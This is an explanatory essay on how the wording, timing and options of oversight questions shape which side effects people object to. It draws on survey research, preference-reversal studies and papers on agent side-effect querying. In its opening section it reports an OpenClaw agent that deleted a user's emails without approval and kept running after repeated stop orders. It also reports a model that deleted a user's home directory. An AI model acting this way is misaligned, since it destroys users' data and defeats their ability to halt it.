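# How the wording and timing of a question change which AI side effects people object to

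## Side effects, the questions asked about them, and three ways a question can vary

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that act on files, accounts and websites instead of only producing text. A side effect is a change that an AI system causes while doing a task but that was not part of the task. Agents often cause side effects, which may be good, bad or neutral. Often only the people affected can tell which, so developers have agents stop and ask. Psychologists and survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers shift with a question's wording, its timing and the alternatives it offers. An agent that acts on such answers may therefore treat the same files differently depending on how it asked.

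### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost much of her personal inbox to an AI agent she had told to ask before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and acts on the user's behalf without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue had tried it for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then pointed it at her real mail. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

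The agent lost the instruction because a language model can work with only so much text at once, its context window, and the real inbox was big enough to fill it. The software then condensed the earlier material to make room, which OpenClaw's users call compaction. This kept the task of tidying the mail but dropped the order to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the result to a JPEG image, which loses detail each time someone compresses it. Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 in the evening she asked what was going on, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop while it kept running commands to clear old mail. She then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. Afterwards the agent wrote her demand for approval into a memory file that compaction leaves alone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking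 about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

The agent never asked Yue a question, so bad wording wasn't the problem. She had asked it for suggestions, and her orders to stop make clear that she objected to losing emails without her approval. They don't show which of those emails she would have agreed to lose if the agent had shown her a list. To find that out, someone would have had to ask her and choose how to word the question.

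Questions are also limited, because a system can ask only about changes it foresees. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement that Willison (2026) also quotes, explained a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given the model full access without a sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch. The model had tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, in order to create a temporary one, and had deleted the real directory by mistake. It had not planned that deletion, so it had no reason to ask the user about it.

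### Why AI systems ask

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why designers cannot list every unwanted side effect in advance. First, side effects are hard to identify beforehand. Second, systems are often used in settings unlike those in which designers tested them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and the problem was discovered only once people in Asia were using the machines. Third, many side effects are bad only because a particular person minds them, and preferences differ between individuals and cultures.

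The last reason, that preferences differ from person to person, is why a question is necessary. A car that minimises travel time will drive fast through a puddle and soak a pedestrian. Its designers can correct this once they think of it, since hardly anyone wants to be soaked, but they have no such fix when preferences differ. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may detect the scratch it has left on a wall and still have no means of knowing that the scratch is undesirable. More sensors would not help, because the robot doesn't know what its owner prefers. Likewise, if the robot can avoid scratches only by working more slowly, how much delay is acceptable depends on how much the owner cares about the wall.

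An oversight query is a question that an AI system or its operator asks a person to learn whether an action or its side effects are acceptable. The person objects by refusing the side effect in advance or condemning it afterwards. Some researchers have designed algorithms that identify which queries are worth asking. Saisubramanian and colleagues are cautious about this approach because collecting feedback is expensive, the feedback may be late or biased, and the system may not represent the world in the same terms as the person.

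Developers have written oversight queries into their rules for agents. In the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include sending emails, deleting files, gaining wider permissions and buying tickets. The last example makes OpenAI's use of the term a little broader than the definition above, since a user may well have ordered the purchase. OpenAI does not want a query at every step. Confirming everything would often be impractical, and a user who faces many trivial requests could start approving all of them out of habit. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI accordingly expects an agent to fill in the details of a vague instruction by itself while keeping its side effects under control, so the few questions it still asks matter a good deal.

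One of the Model Spec's worked examples resembles Yue's case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant starts immediately. In the reply it approves, the assistant warns that both steps could be hard to undo, offers to show the list of newsletters first, proposes archiving the promotional email instead of deleting it, and asks whether that sounds good. This is sensible behaviour, but the assistant also decides for the user how the deletion is described, when they hear about it and what alternatives they are offered. A different version of the question could have left out the warning or the archive option, and some users would probably have answered differently.

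### One folder, several questions

An invented example lets these choices vary one at a time. An office worker tells an AI assistant to free storage space on a shared drive. The assistant finds an old shared folder that it could delete to free enough space. The worker never mentioned the folder, and colleagues may still want its contents. Losing the folder would be the side effect of freeing the space. The assistant could instead compress other files overnight, which is slower but leaves the folder in place.

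| What differs | One version of the query | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "May I delete the old shared folder?" | "May I clear out the old shared folder?" |
| Moment | "May I delete the old shared folder?" | "I have deleted the old shared folder. Was that acceptable?" |
| Options | "Should I delete the old shared folder, yes or no?" | "Should I delete the old shared folder now, or compress other files overnight and keep it?" |

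The folder and the proposed deletion are the same in every row. An assistant that treats the worker's reply as a report of whether the deletion is acceptable should therefore expect the same reply to both versions of the question. If the replies differ, whether anyone is at fault, and who, depends on what else changed between the two versions.

### Same facts, or different facts

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same facts differently. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When people read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. A second group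 read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and 78% of them chose the gamble. The two descriptions of the certain programme are equivalent, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average.

The effect is usually explained as a shift in the reference point, the state of affairs against which a person counts a change as a gain or a loss. The wording "save 200" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "400 will die" encourages them to start from 600 living people and count deaths as losses. Similarly, deleting the folder is a loss compared with the drive as it stands this morning, but keeping it is a loss compared with the tidy drive the worker asked for.

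The strict sense of "framing effect" matters because many rewordings also change the facts presented. If one version of the query says that the deletion will remove 2% of the files on the drive and another says that it will leave 98% of them in place, the content is identical, so a difference in the answers is a framing effect. If one version adds that nobody has opened the folder for two years, the worker has learned something relevant and can reasonably change their mind. Leaving out a fact also changes the content. A query that doesn't mention that there is no backup will get more approvals than one that does, because people who see the shorter version don't know what they are approving.

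Only the first of the table's three rows can meet that standard, and even its wording needs care. Clearing out a cupboard can mean emptying it or just throwing away the rubbish, so someone who agrees to "clear out" may have pictured the assistant keeping the useful files. The pair is a fair test of description alone only if both versions also state that every file will be deleted and that no copy will remain.

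A question asked before the deletion concerns something the worker can still prevent, while one asked afterwards concerns something already done, whose consequences may have begun to show. The reference point may also have shifted, since one worker may still compare the drive with how it was while another has started to use the free space. A difference between answers given before and after is therefore an effect of timing, which may include a framing effect along with ordinary differences in what the person knows and can do. The last row adds the fact that a plan exists which spares the folder. A worker who says yes to deletion in the yes/no version and then picks the overnight plan is not being inconsistent, because deletion was acceptable when the alternative appeared to be a full drive.

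### How researchers detect the difference

To find out whether wording matters, survey researchers use a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample receive different versions of one question. Because the halves are random, they should hold much the same opinions, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the question. Asking the same worker both versions works poorly because most people notice the repetition and try to be consistent.

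Suppose 200 office workers take part. Of the 100 who read "delete", 45 refuse, and of the 100 who read "clear out", 30 refuse. The gap is 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. A split ballot measures the net shift in a group and cannot identify the individuals whose answers depend on the wording. If exactly 45% of all workers would refuse one wording and 30% the other, at least 15% would answer differently depending on which they read. The share could be as high as 75% if everyone who refuses one wording would accept the other.

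An assistant on a shared drive asks one person once, in one wording, and receives a yes or a no. Unlike a survey researcher, it can't ask the other half of a sample a different version of the question and compare the answers. There are few experiments on this exact situation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of agent permissions that opens with Yue's inbox, lists variation in wording and timing among the experiments still to be run. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls and from research on moral judgment, the valuation of environmental damage, and public policy, and each application of it to AI side effects needs its own argument.

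### Three views of a changed answer

Suppose a worker would say no if an assistant asked to "delete" some files but yes if it asked to "clear out" the same files, even after reading in both cases that every file will be removed. There are three views of what the assistant learns from whichever answer it gets.

- **Objections come before the question.** The worker already minds losing the folder or does not, and at least one of the two wordings has measured that attitude badly.
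- **Objections form during the answer.** The worker had no settled attitude to the folder until the query arrived, and built one on the spot out of what its words brought to mind.
- **Wording is evidence.** The worker took the choice of "delete" or "clear out" as a hint about what the folder contains and how much the assistant had checked, so that both answers can be reasonable replies to what each query conveyed.

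## The view that people already hold objections which a good question can measure

A worker who won't let an assistant "delete" a folder, but lets it "clear out" the same folder, may have had one settled attitude all along, which at least one of the questions measured badly. Similarly, two bathroom scales can disagree by a kilogram even though the person standing on them has a definite weight. People also object to things nobody has asked them about. For example, Summer Yue ran to her computer to stop an agent that hadn't asked her anything.

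### An answer as attitude plus error

Survey researchers borrowed their basic model from the psychology of testing, which treats a pupil's mark as a true score plus an error. For an opinion question the error has two parts:

answer = true attitude + bias + random error

A person's true attitude stays the same whichever version of the question they read. Bias comes from the question and, in the simplest version of the model, shifts every reader's answer by the same amount in the same direction. Random error covers whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as a misread word, and averages out to zero over many answers.

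People whose attitudes stay fixed can still give opposite answers to a yes/no question when its wording changes. Suppose a worker's objection to losing a folder is 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the worker says no whenever that objection plus any measurement error exceeds 50. If the word "delete" adds 10 points, the total is 65 and the worker refuses. If "clear out" subtracts 10, the total is 45 and the worker agrees. A colleague at 90 would refuse both versions and one at 10 would accept both, so wording should mainly sway people with middling attitudes.

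Asking more often, or asking more people, reduces random error but not bias, because the question biases every answer in the same way. Comparing two wordings can reveal bias, but it shows only how much the results differ, not how far either is from the truth. In the invented survey of 200 office workers, 45% refused when the question said "delete" and 30% refused when it said "clear out". Perhaps 45% really object and "clear out" hides some of those objections, or perhaps 30% do and "delete" alarms another 15%. The true figure could also lie between the two, or outside them if both questions err in the same direction.

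Researchers can often check answers to factual questions against records. For example, the electoral register shows whether people who say they voted did so. No such record exists of who minds losing a folder, and the nearest substitute is what people do later, such as restoring the folder from a backup or complaining that it is gone.

### Preferences that practice brings out

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which explains why people with stable preferences might still answer erratically. He suggested that people have to discover their preferences. In an unfamiliar situation with little at stake, they act on impulse and on whatever catches their attention. Their choices become more consistent once they have made similar choices several times, seen the results and had something to gain or lose. In the last stage, they also take into account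 that other people are choosing sensibly. Plott was writing about markets and group decisions, so applying the idea to AI assistants is an extension.

A worker's answer to the first request about a shared folder would belong to the impulsive stage, because the worker responds in two seconds and has never seen the consequences of losing a folder. By the twentieth request, perhaps after a colleague has come looking for a missing file, the answers should depend on the folder and very little on the verb in the request.

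*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a study of AI agents that help people plan school schedules, gives the example of a transport coordinator who may not know how much disruption they can tolerate until they see how much money it would save. Plott would say that the savings helped the coordinator discover how much they cared about disruption, while a sceptic would say that the coordinator had no view until the figure appeared. A single change of mind fits both accounts. Plott's would have stronger support if coordinators who first saw the plan in different forms ended up, after practice, with the same tolerance.

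### A robot that asks about carpets, doors and boxes

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, built an algorithm on the assumption that the user's objections already exist. They describe the world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open, whether a carpet is clean and where a box stands. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. The agent has a complete model of what its actions do and lacks only a full list of the features that the user is content for it to change.

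The agent sorts the features into those it may change (free), those it must never change (locked), and those the user hasn't told it about (unknown). For the user, every feature is either free or locked. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's free and locked sets are incomplete but correct, so any feature the agent lists as free or locked has the same status for the user.

The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A safely-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward among policies that never enter a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. This is strict, because the agent may not open a door of unknown status even if it shuts it again.

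In the running example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. On each of two slower routes, the robot pushes a box aside and then opens a closed door. The user knows that the boxes may hold something fragile, but the robot doesn't. A fourth, even slower route goes around all the boxes but still requires opening the door.

The room also contains a third box and another closed door that none of these routes touches, so asking about them would waste the user's time. An unknown feature is relevant only if, under some set of answers, the best policy would change it. To find the relevant features, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change. This gives the route across the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which adds the door and the first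 box. Locking the first box as well adds the second. The four relevant features have 16 possible combinations of locks, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them.

### Choosing what to ask

Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once, with a question about at most *k* features. Call the features it asks about Q, and the unknown features that really are free C. After the reply, the robot may change only those unknown features that are in both sets. The value of the query is therefore the value of the best plan that the reply permits:

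u(Q, C) = the highest value of any policy that changes no locked feature, and no unknown feature outside Q ∩ C

The robot has to choose Q without knowing C, so it prepares for the worst. For each possible query it imagines an adversary who picks the free features C, and a rival query Q′ of the same size, so as to make Q look as bad as possible. The resulting gap is the query's maximum regret:

MR(Q) = the largest value of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C), over all Q′ and C

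The minimax-regret query is the one whose maximum regret is smallest. Suppose the carpet route takes 10 steps, the route that moves the first box takes 12, the route that moves the second box takes 13, and the route around the boxes takes 18. A detour that changes no feature of unknown status takes 30. The robot may ask about two features.

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
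| Carpet and door | Only the door and first box are free, so it takes 18 steps where 12 were possible | 6 |
| Carpet and first box | Only the door and first box are free, so it takes 30 steps where 12 were possible | 18 |
| Door and first box | Only the carpet is free, so it takes 30 steps where 10 were possible | 20 |

The other three pairs can each cost at least 18 steps, so the robot should ask about the carpet and the door.

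Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets in random places. It always found a minimax-regret query, and as *k* grew it was much faster than checking every possible query. A simulated user answered every question from a fixed list, without error. The results show that the robot chooses well if such a list exists, but they are not evidence that people have one.

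A refinement sketched by Zhang and colleagues helps the view. A door may be "revertible", meaning that the robot may open it as long as it is shut again by the end of the task. An owner worried about the cat might refuse "May I open the door?" but agree to "May I open the door and close it behind me?" The owner's attitude is the same in both cases, but the first question was too coarse to capture it. Some apparent wording effects could arise this way, because people silently fill in a detail that the question left out.

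### When no safe plan is known

In the invented example, the robot could always fall back on the detour, which was safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot with no such fallback. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. A safe policy must also reach the goal here, because otherwise the robot could satisfy the user by standing still.

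To plan its questions, the robot needs a probability that each unknown feature is free. One of the paper's examples amounts to two routes through the same door, each of which also requires moving a different box. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6. A robot that asks about a box first, because a yes is more likely, asks 2.24 questions on average. One that asks about the door first averages 1.7, because a no rules out both routes.

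These probabilities describe what the robot doesn't know about the user. The user's list stays fixed, as it did in 2018. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the user understands the features the same way the robot does. That is reasonable for "the position of a box", but a worker may have forgotten what is in "the old shared folder", so someone would first have to write a question that makes the assumption true.

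### Tolerance as a matter of degree

Sorting everything into free and locked is crude, because an owner may prefer some dirt on a rug to a robot that takes ten times longer to push a box around it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) therefore gives each user a tolerance level, which determines how heavily a side effect counts against a plan. This approach still assumes that people already hold objections which a question can measure, but it uses a scale instead of a yes/no list.

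Their simulations of box-pushing and driving show how the method of asking can distort what an agent learns. When the agent asks a simulated person to approve or reject actions, it can't tell a mild side effect from a severe one. When it watches demonstrations, it treats every action the person didn't demonstrate as unacceptable, although several may be fine. Agents that learned by different methods behaved differently even though they were trying to learn the same penalties. This is a good argument for the view, because it shows that different methods can give different results even when the underlying objections haven't changed.

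### A survey of attitudes to side effects

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes two surveys that Saisubramanian ran with Roberts and Zilberstein. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for a preliminary questionnaire, then invited 300 of them to take both surveys. Each survey produced 183 valid responses. One was about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride when it drives fast through potholes and jerks its passengers when it brakes hard at stop signs.

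The surveys addressed four questions:

- **Would people tolerate side effects that don't threaten safety?** They chose low, medium or high tolerance. Answers varied with severity, and people would generally accept mild to moderate effects but wanted as few as possible.
- **Would side effects reduce their trust?** The options ran from not trusting the system to be capable, through losing trust if it didn't adapt over time, to no change in trust. Saisubramanian concludes that side effects could affect trust.
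- **Would they help the system?** They were willing to give feedback, mark out areas where it could operate safely or rearrange its surroundings.
- **Would they accept slower or less efficient work?** They generally would, and more readily for the car. Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps.

These answers make sense, and they depend on severity, as one would expect if people have attitudes that a question can pick up. But people who made up their minds on the spot would also object more to a worse side effect, because they can judge from the description how bad it is. As Saisubramanian describes the surveys, they varied the machine and the side effect but kept the wording of each case the same. They therefore show which side effects people say they would accept, but not whether a different description would have changed their answers.

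People's willingness to give feedback is the more useful result for designers, because every method of learning objections from people depends on it. But the survey respondents were predicting how willing they would be, and they might feel differently after an assistant has asked them dozens of questions in a day.

### Learning which changes matter

If people already hold objections to side effects, a system could learn to predict them and ask less often. The main alternative is a general rule against large changes, whether or not anyone objects to them. *Low impact*, an AI alignment article on Arbital, makes the case for such a rule because deciding which parts of the world matter is a complicated question of human values, and a list of forbidden changes could miss something disastrous. An agent told to paint all cars pink should therefore do it while disturbing as little else as possible.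 Researchers have since turned this idea into algorithms such as attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this method with guarantees on how often violations occur.

In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for learning from people instead. Christiano's agent would avoid a change if it predicted that a person, when asked, would call the change "problematic". Nobody would have to list every forbidden change. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many things, but it would still behave well if it handled that uncertainty cautiously.

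Christiano then compared learning from people with using a hand-written impact measure. Suppose the agent can't grasp what makes a change important to people but can recognise a big one. If 1% of big changes are important, it can still give each big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict no worse than that, so an agent that learns from people should do at least as well as one that starts with a measure of size. Christiano added that learning had a better record than writing such definitions by hand, and that "low impact" seemed unlikely to have a neat one.

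Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created the article, doubted that the learned predictions would stay accurate once a more capable agent made plans unlike any in its training. He also pointed out that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day cover 440 items, so they will miss a catastrophe that the system ranks 1,000th on its list of possible problems. Arbital suggests using an impact measure to decide what to ask about, starting with the largest changes. This would combine the two approaches, since people would still say which changes they minded.

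Both objections are compatible with there being something to learn. But Christiano's agent predicts what a person would say "when asked", and a person can be asked in more than one way. If people judge the same change differently when asked whether it is "acceptable" instead of "problematic", two agents trained on the two questions will avoid different side effects.

### When the list depends on the wording

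Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that their agent never changes a feature the user has locked, because it changes only features it lists as free to change. Each feature on that list either was there from the start, and is assumed to be free for the user too, or was added after the user approved it. The guarantee holds only if the features the user has locked stay the same however the agent asks.

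Suppose instead that the shared folder is free when the worker reads "clear out" and locked when the worker reads "delete", although both questions make clear that every file will be removed. An assistant that asks with "clear out" gets a yes, adds the folder to its free list and deletes it, even though the worker would have objected if the question had said "delete". The guarantee then holds only for the wording the assistant used. This inference rests on Zhang and colleagues' definitions, but they don't draw it themselves.

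Minimax regret doesn't protect against the effects of wording, because the imagined adversary can change which features are free and which ones a rival query covers, but not how the question is phrased. The algorithm optimizes what to ask, and someone else chooses the wording.

Even if every attitude is fixed, random error also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a user approves ten features and each approval has an independent 2% chance of being a slip. The chance that at least one approved feature is really locked is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Asking again about each feature would catch most slips, but it would not correct bias, because a misleading question tends to get the same answer each time.

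Someone who holds the measurement view can respond in two ways. They can count a feature as free to change only if the user approves the change under several wordings, which requires extra questions. Or they can say that some questions are better than others and that the guarantee should apply to the best one. This second response needs a standard for a good question that doesn't depend on the answer it produces. Otherwise, "better" would just mean "more likely to get the reply we expected". A designer could check whether the question states every consequence that matters to the worker, and whether the worker can say afterwards what will happen to the files. It would also help if the worker had experienced the results of earlier answers.

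### What the view predicts

If people hold objections before they are asked, their answers should converge as questions improve. If both halves of a split ballot get the same full account of what will happen to the folder, the gap between answers to the "delete" and "clear out" wordings should narrow. It should narrow further among people who have made such decisions before and will bear the consequences. Answers should also end up the same whichever wording people saw first, and they should match what people later do, such as restoring the folder or leaving it deleted.

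A gap between people's answers to two wordings would count heavily against the view if it stayed just as wide among informed and experienced people with something to lose. It would also count heavily against the view if two groups each settled on a steady answer, but the answer differed depending on how the assistant had first worded the question. Getting the same answer to both wordings isn't enough to confirm the view, because users who have learned to approve every request will also answer "delete" and "clear out" the same way, and some of them will later want their files back.

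## The view that objections are formed while the question is being answered

A question can measure someone's attitude to a folder only if that attitude already exists. A worker who hasn't opened the old shared folder for two years may never have thought about losing it, and may form an opinion only when the assistant asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires explaining how they judge pitches. One calls them as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." After reviewing two decades of experiments on choice, Slovic sided with the third umpire.

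### Answers from people without opinions

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions three times. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) tested the extreme assumption that everyone either holds a fixed opinion or answers at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second answer would not help predict their third. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted this assumption almost perfectly. On the others the fit was close, but a few people seemed to have really changed their minds.

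Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who holds no view. Converse thought such people answer out of politeness, because they feel they should pick one of the options an interviewer has offered. A worker who gets a yes/no question from an assistant is in a similar position, since neither button means "I have no view".

Later surveys showed similar instability. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that when Americans answered the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

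Unstable answers don't prove that people lack attitudes, because random error also makes answers unstable. Random error is a less plausible explanation when people contradict themselves in a predictable direction.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

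| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one they chose. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time, whereas carelessness should have produced many reversals in both directions. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, since students felt just as strongly about the choices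 that their prices contradicted. When 14 students played for real money after lengthy instructions, prices contradicted 56% of choices of the safer bet and 11% of choices of the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people process the same bet differently for each task. To name a price in dollars, they start from the $16 they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. Choosing offers no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

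In a recorded interview, Lichtenstein showed a student that his answers could lose him points. He had chosen a bet that was almost certain to win 400 points instead of a long shot at 1,600, but he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, she proposes selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the bet he prefers, and buying that bet back for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. The student agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but he thought it would be wrong to price the long shot below 400, and he still said he would be happier playing the near-certain bet. He might have been able to say which answer was wrong if one of them had misreported a settled preference.

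The effect also appears outside the laboratory and in decisions unrelated to gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino customers reversed their preferences too. Slovic describes a comparison of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

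An assistant could likewise ask the worker to choose between deleting the folder and waiting overnight, or ask how long the worker would wait to keep it. If the pattern carries over, some workers would choose to keep the folder but, when asked how long they would wait, give a time too short to save it.

Economists tried to eliminate the reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment around thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that people behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared in market experiments where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts this result. But the traders may have learned a consistent way to price bets during the experiment, in which case the market created their preferences instead of revealing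 existing ones. Either way, a worker who answers an assistant once, with no penalty for inconsistency, is more like the students than the traders.

### An answer as a sample of considerations

Zaller and Feldman proposed a model of how people answer when they have no fixed position. It assumes that most people hold considerations, or reasons for favouring one side, on both sides of most issues, but that only some come to mind at any moment, especially those they have thought about recently. In the model, people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and someone in a hurry may think of only one.

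For example, a teacher told interviewers in May 1987 that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which presumably made them think about fairness.

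To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the worker has three reasons to keep the shared folder: nobody could recover the files, a colleague may want them, and the worker once lost a report this way. The worker also has two reasons to remove it: the drive is full, and most old folders are junk. All five reasons carry equal weight. Suppose also that the word "delete" makes each reason to keep the folder twice as likely to come to mind as each reason to remove it, and that "clear out" does the opposite, even though it is clear from both questions that every file will go.

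This works like a lottery in which each reason that is more likely to come to mind has two tickets and every other reason has one. With "delete", 6 of the 8 tickets are for reasons to keep the folder, so a worker who answers on the first thought refuses 75% of the time. With "clear out", 3 of the 7 tickets are for those reasons, and the worker refuses 43% of the time. A worker who thinks for longer draws more reasons, without repeats, and goes with the majority.

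| Reasons that come to mind | Refuses "delete" | Refuses "clear out" |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 43% |
| Three | 87% | 46% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

In this example, a little more thought makes the effect of wording larger, because the worker thinks of several reasons and the wording skews each one in the same direction. The effect disappears only when the worker considers every reason.

Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a 1987 survey in which people answered policy questions twice, a month apart, and described their thoughts. Among people who did so just after answering, those whose remarks all supported the same side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time, but there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue. Remarks from a single interview, however, hardly predicted who would change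 their answer. People like the teacher seem not to notice the conflict while answering, so an assistant that then asks "Are you sure?" may just prompt the same thoughts again.

Supporters of the measurement view can accept much of this. If 80% of someone's considerations favour one side, the model predicts that they will take that side about 80% of the time over many interviews, and that tendency could count as a stable attitude. But the worker in the example has one tendency when the question uses "delete" and another when it uses "clear out". Supporters could reply that the true attitude is the answer the worker would give with all five reasons in mind, which here is a refusal. That is a good reply when the reasons are few and the worker already has them, but a fuller question may also supply reasons the worker never had.

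Looking back at a book that developed the model further, Zaller (2012) acknowledged that the model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problems in data about AI. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people, called annotators, favour in ratings or comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers without first checking whether they reflect preferences at all.

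Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful various prompts are. Neither dataset concerns the side effects of an agent's actions. They found prompts with similar meanings by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

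In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main figure is 136 of 683 (20%), but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The PRISM share therefore depends heavily on which pairs one counts.

Among PRISM's inconsistent pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted the cases by hand:

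| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

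These percentages cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators in general. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. That result partly follows from the method, because the coders had asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

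The researchers studied wording with three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

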